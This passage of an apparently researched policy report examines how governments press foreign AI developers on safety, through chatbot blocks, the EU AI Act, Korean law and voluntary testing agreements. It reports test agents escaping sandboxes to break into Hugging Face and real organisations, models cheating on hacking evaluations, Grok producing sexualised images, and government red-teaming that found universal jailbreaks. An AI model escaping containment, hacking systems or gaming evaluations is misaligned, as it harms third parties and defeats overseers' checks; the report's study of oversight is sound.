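| Check before return | The ministry accepted the letter and promised to verify it afterwards | The regulator accepted X's explanations and "initial confirmations" | Several agencies carried out a technical assessment |

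Indonesia and Malaysia said they would keep watching, and Indonesia said it might block Grok again. The Philippine pledge is the most specific and came with the most checking.

The blocks don't explain everything X did that month. X announced its main curbs on 14 January (Channels TV, 2026), after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, but Britain was also pressing X. Ofcom, the British regulator for online services, had demanded an explanation on 5 January, giving X four days to reply, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block a service. That is probably a bigger threat to X than losing Grok's users in three Southeast Asian countries. The Philippine block began two days after X's announcement, so it can't have caused the curbs, and it may have been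 short because xAI could already point to them.

Indonesia and Malaysia kept their blocks in place after 14 January, which suggests that they wanted more than a public announcement. They got a letter, a meeting and promises that, as reported, are too general to tell apart from what X had already announced.

Later evidence suggests that the safeguards were incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that X's changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok assistant, and that on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, two days after Indonesia began to restore access, found that the chatbot still made sexualised images for nine reporters, even when they warned it that the people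 shown did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the story, reported that the public Grok account on X was no longer producing such images in the same numbers. The reporters were testing X's general curbs, so their results do not show whether xAI kept its promise to the Philippines. The results are consistent with Taylor Wessing's account, in which X had mostly dealt with publicly visible images.

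Britain's slower method has produced little on Grok so far. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, and Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom did find that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately without a fine or a block, though the problem had little to do with Grok. Any findings Ofcom issues will at least rest on evidence it collected using legal powers, and none of the three blocks produced such evidence before Grok returned.

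### Canada and OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about her disturbing conversations with ChatGPT since June 2025 and had banned her account then, but did not tell the police until after the shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February, where the company presented no plan. Canadian ministers said they would give it a chance to present one before turning to legislation.

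OpenAI sent a letter two days later. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that the company promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, links to local helplines and more effort to catch banned users who return. The last promise mattered because the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI also wrote that under its "enhanced" rules it would have referred the banned account to the police.

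It isn't clear that Canada caused that last change. OpenAI had updated its thresholds for police referral "several months ago", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* says the company tightened its rules after the shooting. Both may be true if OpenAI changed its rules twice, but the rule that would have led it to refer this case to police seems to come from the earlier change.

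Solomon complained that the letter contained no detailed plan for carrying out its promises, and he spoke to Altman by video on 4 March. *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (Global News, 2026) gives the minister's list of what Altman agreed to, which includes a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force. BetaKit notes that much of the list closely mirrors the letter. The additions were a report on OpenAI's new systems for spotting high-risk users and repeat offenders, and a review of past cases. OpenAI would apply its new rules to accounts it had flagged earlier and report to the police any that it should have referred. An OpenAI spokesperson described the call to BetaKit but did not specifically confirm the review.

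Solomon also said that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 10 April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. Protocols are the company's procedures, such as when its staff escalate a worrying conversation. Reading them is a weaker check than testing a model, but it is more than Indonesia or Malaysia obtained before they let Grok return, because a government body could compare a promise with the company's own documents.

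The threatened law progressed more slowly. Canada's earlier online harms bill had never passed, and on 10 April Solomon still did not say whether the new one would cover chatbots. In a separate privacy inquiry, Canadian regulators found in May that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start (PPC Land, 2026).

OpenAI responded to the minister's weak threat in two days, probably because it also faced grieving families, police inquiries and hostile press coverage, and because a contact list and a referral rule required little of it. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the promises "cold comfort" and argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds when they face no consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, told Osman that "regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not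 to incentivize it". Their objection has force, since OpenAI can change its referral rules again without the federal government's approval.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that low mandatory thresholds for reporting chatbot users could harm privacy, and compared the idea to asking Google to monitor emails. A badly drawn rule would harm OpenAI's users more than the company, which gives up almost nothing when it reports more Canadians to the police.

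### When the company threatens to leave

Companies can also threaten to withdraw a product unless a government softens its demands. In May 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT as a high-risk system, which would bring heavy duties. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, publicly accused him of blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

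OpenAI's threat to leave the EU was not believable, because the company would have given up one of its largest markets over a text that legislators were still writing. It could get much of what it wanted by lobbying instead. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own, lighter duties rather than treating them all as high-risk. OpenAI meanwhile expanded in the EU through its Irish subsidiary.

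Meta carried out a smaller threat. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which would handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that read images, and the licence for Llama 4 did the same in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other firms had built on these models.

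Meta lost no sales by withholding Llama models from the EU, because it gives the weights away, and its advertising business in Europe carried on as before. The harm fell on European developers who obeyed the licence. Meta's main complaint was about privacy law, which the EU did not rewrite to get the models. Withholding them put little pressure on the EU because its citizens could use other open models.

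Canada provides the clearest comparison because two companies faced the same law. The Online News Act of June 2023 required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news that appeared on them. Meta and Google both said they would remove news instead. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023 and kept the block in place through that summer's wildfires and the April 2025 federal election. In November 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the government's earlier estimate of C$172 million.

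The outcome in each case depended on how much the company needed news. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google had more reason to pay because a search engine is worse if it cannot find news, though its willingness to walk away seems to have lowered the price. The law also applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could comply by dropping it.

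A host government that asks for safety practices should expect companies to withdraw the affected feature instead, as Meta did with news in Canada. Canada wanted money for publishers and got nothing from Meta, but a regulator that objects to an image-editing tool may be content if the company switches the tool off, which is close to what the Philippines asked of xAI. Withdrawal hurts the host when the demand covers the whole model, because its hospitals and businesses would lose everything they use the model for.

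### Changes to training and release

In these cases, governments obtained changes to how a finished product works for people in a particular place: a notice, an age question, an image filter, a telephone number for the police. Some changes spread further, as OpenAI's forms did across Europe. None of the blocks changed how a company trained a model or delayed a release worldwide.

The harms that led to the blocks were easy to see. Anyone could ask Grok for an indecent picture, so a ministry knew what to demand and a reporter could check whether the fix worked. A ministry may see no sign of a dangerous ability that a model picks up in training. The companies could also make their changes in days, while retraining a frontier model takes far longer than any of these blocks lasted.

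However, none of the four governments asked for more. The Garante did not order OpenAI to retrain GPT-4, and no government has yet blocked a chatbot to obtain testing before release. So the cases don't prove that a block would fail to obtain such measures. The costs make failure likely for a country with a small share of the company's revenue, but a large market, or several countries acting together, might do better.

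Ireland's Data Protection Commission has got Meta and X to change how they train AI models, through discussions and through the courts. In June 2024, after long discussions with the commission, Meta paused its plan to train models on the public posts of adults in Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data and filters on what the models produce. In August 2024, the commission urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on the public posts of its EU users. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

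Both companies made concessions on training, but only for Europeans' data. The commission had authority over them because it is the EU's lead regulator for their handling of that data. Neither result gave it a say over the rest of the training data, the dangerous abilities a model might acquire or the date of its release. The X case also shows how narrow such a win can be, since Grok was undressing people in photographs at users' request sixteen months after X agreed to leave Europeans' posts out of the model's training.

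Blocks can also fail. The Garante banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy in January 2025, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. DeepSeek made no concessions that would have let it return, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. The company evidently valued Italian users less than OpenAI did. Because it publishes its models' weights, Italian firms can still run the models on their own machines.

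## Can binding law reach a developer based abroad?

A government can write a law that covers a foreign company, but it also needs a way to enforce it. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A European or Korean regulator therefore relies on any local subsidiary, the money local customers owe the company, and the company's wish to keep selling there. The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to use this leverage to change safety practices. Its current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether" the company is in the EU.

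### Which models the AI Act covers

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Apps, programming interfaces, cloud services and downloads all count, so a developer can't avoid the Act by keeping its servers outside the EU. A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. No national regulator shares this job, so a company can't change regulators as OpenAI did when its Irish subsidiary removed it from the Garante's oversight.

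Every developer must document its model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties under Article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model;
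- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the machines and buildings that house it, against attack.

The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so frontier developers passed the threshold years ago. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. Developers that publish their weights are not exempt from Article 55, which matters because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

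These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a company must report an incident. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, covers both. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, checks each model against that limit before release and sends the AI Office a report. It must generally bring in outside evaluators too. A first incident report is due within two days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

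Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it another way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025. Meta refused, which does not release it from Article 55. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A year later, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) still described Meta as the notable exception among the leading Western developers.

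The signatures are weaker evidence of European bargaining power than they seem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their own rules for testing dangerous abilities in 2023 and 2024, so much of the Code required little change from them. They did accept a new obligation to show their results to a public authority that can fine them.

### The powers in force since August 2026

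For the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a company to correct its practices or reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

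The right of access goes much further than anything governments obtained by blocking chatbots. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, and for any level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous twelve months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. Before fining a company, it must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

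Access to models may be slower in practice. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model.

Because the cap on fines depends on worldwide turnover, a fine can be large relative to a company's EU sales. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, of which $6 billion comes from the EU. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, or a fifth of its EU sales. The developer would do a good deal of extra testing to avoid that. It might not accept a worldwide delay that cost $2 billion, unless it also expected further fines or an order that kept its next models out of the EU.

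A company with no staff or revenue in Europe has much less to lose. DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it was not subject to European law. The Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from such a company, and it cannot recall weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

The AI Office is also small. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. On its AI Act help desk, the European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says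 it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

### The first requests

The first cases concern incidents from the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code to its test environment, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the solutions to its test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) attributes these to an error by Irregular, a testing partner, that left the models connected to the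 internet.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted on 31 July in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the 26th. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks Article 55.

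On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the AI Office had asked, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, the AI Office had asked for more because it found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

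It isn't clear that the October requests were new. They covered the same subjects as the August safety requests, and Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had disclosed incidents, as the Act requires, but that she did not have the whole picture and wanted to know how many there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

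The replies to these questions arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

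The Commission has written answers from the companies but has not announced any finding, fine or order to change a model. The companies risk a fine if those answers are false. Canada's AI minister had no such penalty available when OpenAI wrote to him.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The agents escaped during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He said the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and called it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

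Four members of the European Parliament also think the Act leaves out testing, but they want the gap closed because it exposes Europeans to dangerous experiments. Their reading is awkward for the Commission because one of them, Brando Benifei, was a main architect of the law.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the break-in did affect customers in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has taken the same position publicly.

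The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exclusion also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned break-in does not fit that definition well.

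The outcome may depend on which models escaped. The exclusion covers only work done before release, so it helps a developer much less if the model was already on sale in the EU. If the model was new, the Commission could still argue that the developer had managed the model's risks badly. Bloomberg's sources describe roughly this kind of case, in which risk assessment failed during internal research.

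If the Commission loses this argument in court, it will have little say over the period in which models acquire their dangerous abilities. If it wins, it can examine how American companies run tests in California whenever a mistake there causes harm in Europe. The four members of parliament also regret that the EU gave up plans to make AI providers liable for the damage they cause. A liability law might have given victims a claim whether or not the AI Act covers tests.

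### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

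A decree implementing the law sets three conditions, all of which a system must meet: its training used at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology of its time, and its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The EU presumes risk from training compute alone, and the company has to argue otherwise, whereas a company in Korea can dispute any of the three conditions. When the law took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that no model yet met all three.

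It is debatable whether Article 32 obliges a developer to evaluate its models. The Korean word it uses, *pyeongga*, can mean either "assessment" or "evaluation", but the article applies it to risks and does not mention testing the model. A written analysis might therefore be enough, unless the ministry's detailed rules demand more. This reading is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate models.

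A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three size tests: 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in total revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the safety results, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own. Press reports in January named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the tests.

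The law's largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year, so no developer faced one in 2026. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a breach, which could worry a company with millions of Korean users more than the fine would. Still, the law gives a foreign developer little financial reason to do more than it already does.

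### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most other governments have even less to work with. In Schwab et al., five researchers studied the official texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on four topics: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a topic. An outside expert reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

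Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four matters, and eleven address all four. But only 22% of the provisions are binding, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions are in guidance and strategy papers. Bans cover what people do with AI almost four times as often as what an AI system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait until someone misuses a model.

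Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. An institute that discovers a model is good at breaking into power grids can't delay its release. It can only warn the developer or other parts of the government and hope they respond.

The 22% figure gives a one-line reporting rule the same weight as the central duty of a statute. The sample isn't random, since the team chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read. It excludes defence rules and companies' voluntary commitments, and it counts France and Germany separately from the EU, although the AI Act applies in both.

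### Whether EU rules spread to other countries

Countries without enforceable rules might benefit from the EU's rules if developers follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It occurs when the EU market is too valuable to leave, EU rules are stricter than others, and a company finds it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than to keep a separate version for Europe. Only the last condition is disputed for AI.

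Christoph (2026) argues that AI developers can easily treat Europe separately. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere, with full documentation for Europeans and the legal minimum for everyone else. The second set of paperwork costs little because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but thinks the EU could shape those models only if it set its requirements early enough.

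Iradukunda (2025) thinks the Code of Practice already has this wider effect. Its safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would cost so much that signatories will follow the Code worldwide.

Comparing costs, here with invented numbers, can test the two arguments against each other. Suppose a filter that refuses certain requests would cost a developer $10 million to run for Europe alone, but would lose it $100 million in sales if applied worldwide. The developer would then use the filter only in Europe. Now suppose a change in training would lose $200 million in sales worldwide, while training a second model for Europe would cost $1 billion. The developer would then release the changed model everywhere, as Iradukunda expects. But it could also stay out of Europe. If European sales of that model would bring in only $150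 million in profit, leaving is cheapest, and the rest of the world gets the model unchanged. Meta kept its most capable Llama models out of the EU at little cost to itself.

The answer also differs between the duties in Article 55.

| Duty | Can a developer do it for the EU alone? | What other countries gain |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Hardly, if it sells the same model everywhere | A better-tested model, but no right to see the results |
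| Reduce systemic risks | Yes for filters, only at great cost for training | Safer training, but perhaps not the filters |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Nothing, unless the EU or the developer shares the reports |
| Secure the weights | No, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere | The same protection as the EU |

Past behaviour mostly supports Christoph. OpenAI extended many of its Italian changes to the rest of Europe, and X agreed to exclude only Europeans' posts from Grok's training. Developers apply their safety frameworks worldwide, but they wrote the first ones before the Code existed. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks too, so it is hard to say how much of their testing they do because of the EU.

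The EU's influence on other governments is easier to see, though it is mostly on vocabulary. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the AI Act, and many of the twenty jurisdictions now address the same matters, but few have copied its binding duties. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample, but a developer would lose far less by leaving either country than by leaving the EU.

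Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that the EU can repeat with AI the success of its privacy law. Extraterritorial technology rules used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them. The US government now treats control over American AI development as a strategic matter, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on AI deployment in their own territory.

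The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would test his view, since they concern how American companies handle models during development. The Commission may find it easiest to settle for fuller incident reports, which place little burden on the developers. Other countries would benefit from those reports only if someone shared them.

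## What do governments gain from voluntary testing agreements?

Outside the EU, a government that wants to examine a foreign developer's model before release generally needs the developer's consent. Several governments have signed memoranda of understanding with developers, which record what each side intends to do and usually have no legal force. Britain has the longest experience with voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models before release by early 2024, and has never had the power to require developers to provide them.

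### What the memorandums contain

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed memorandums with three developers in 2025. The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), was signed in February. It deals mostly with public services, economic data and supply chains, and adds that Anthropic will continue its existing research with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in July, is even looser. Its four short sections use the word "may" five times, including about a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum gives testers the right to see a model before release.

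DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) goes further. Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models under the agreement, which runs for 36 months. The text does not specify how long before release this access starts or whether testers can switch the safeguards off. The UK's agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although the laboratory is in London.

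Anthropic has similar agreements with several governments in Asia and the Pacific. The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum in April that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) announces an exchange of methods for evaluating models. Anthropic also agreed with South Korea's science ministry to evaluate how safely its models behave in Korean. The Singapore agreement of October 2026 covers model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*.

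| Agreement | Testing access | Research | Infrastructure | Duration | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | None stated | Continues existing work with the institute | Will explore securing the AI supply chain | None stated | None |
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | None stated | May explore joint safety research | May explore joining AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | None stated | None |
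| Britain and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Joint work on safety, security and resilience | Support for automated laboratories | 36 months | None |
| Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 | None announced | Exchange of evaluation methods | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | None stated | Technical exchanges, possible work with universities | Anthropic will follow Australia's expectations for data centres and intends to give local researchers access to its infrastructure | None stated | None |
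| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Testing work, but no priority access before release | Exchanges on evaluation, shared research and data | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The British texts are "not legally binding", and the Australian one is "not intended to have legal effect". A company that ignores them risks embarrassing itself and losing a customer's goodwill. The governments gave up little in return, since all four texts leave them free to buy from other companies.

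Company announcements can promise more than the agreements they describe. Anthropic announced that it would take part in "joint safety and security evaluations" with Australia's institute, a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum. The company may well do so, but if its management changed its mind, an Australian minister could cite only a press release.

Singapore's agreement with Anthropic gives the government much less than it wanted on incidents. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* reports that K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said the day before the office opened that Singapore and many other countries wanted "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, promised to share information "as quickly as we responsibly can". The Business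 Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* reports that he also said Singapore would not get priority access to models before their commercial release.

In Britain, at least, developers have let the government test their models without a memorandum. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Anthropic as saying it let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The institute tested OpenAI's o1 that December. Both tests came before any of the three memorandums. The two companies also refer to separate agreements with the institute, which probably contain the working terms.

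In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for the American government's access to major new models before and after release. Google made a comparable promise to Britain sixteen months later.

### How the British institute tests a model

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out the institute's method in October 2024. The institute asks the developer for the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. Testers need the second version because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how. They also ask to turn safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training. The developer's specialists should talk to them regularly and share internal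 test results.

Testing has three levels, and a worrying result at one triggers the next.

1. Automated tests put many questions and tasks to the model, and software marks the answers. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report.
2. Staff then spend one to two weeks looking for abilities that the automated tests missed and trying new ways around the safeguards.
3. Specialists in, say, biology or hacking probe the model in depth for several weeks. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

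Testing a model that causes concern at every level would therefore take more than a month. A developer that hands over its model two weeks before launch leaves time for the first level and perhaps part of the second. To save time, the institute writes its tests and drafts its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though nobody knows exactly how similar the two must be.

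The institute reports its findings to the developer before release but keeps some of its methods secret, because a developer that knew every question could train its model to pass. For the same reason, it wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests. The public sees only selected results. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, notes that the institute is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe or unsafe.

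Test results are also harder to interpret than a simple pass or fail. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study in which giving AI agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared, so a test that uses too little can make a model look weaker than it is. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a good score may mean that the model found a shortcut.

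### A test that changed a safeguard

The best-documented case concerns OpenAI's defences against people who want help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how British testers worked on these defences from May 2025 until the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American institute's new name.

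OpenAI gave the British team unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI model that monitored conversations for danger. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep trying. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on many different requests. The two teams met about once a week. Each time the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the defences and the testers tried again.

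The British team produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to a few by retraining its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. According to OpenAI, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attempt succeeded.

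American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer. Combined with another attack, these could have let a skilled intruder impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers examined several versions of the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and found a universal jailbreak that the classifiers could not detect. The company redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that technique.

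Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to publish a success. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access was in-depth and included non-public tools and safeguard details. But nobody published how often attacks succeeded before and after the British work, and a dozen reports could describe anything from trivial to serious gaps. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

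Still, Britain got the companies to change safeguards that protect their users everywhere, and the changes began before release. No government obtained this by blocking a chatbot. Countries that contributed nothing to the testing also benefit. Neither company reported delaying a launch or retraining its main model because of what the testers found.

### Why companies agree

Developers benefit from these agreements partly because the government gives them useful help for free. UK AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A developer can hire good hackers and biologists, but it cannot easily find out what intelligence agencies know about who is trying to build a weapon and where they get stuck. The institute says modelling such risks in detail often requires highly sensitive information. Anthropic also cites governments' knowledge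 of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis as a reason to let them test models.

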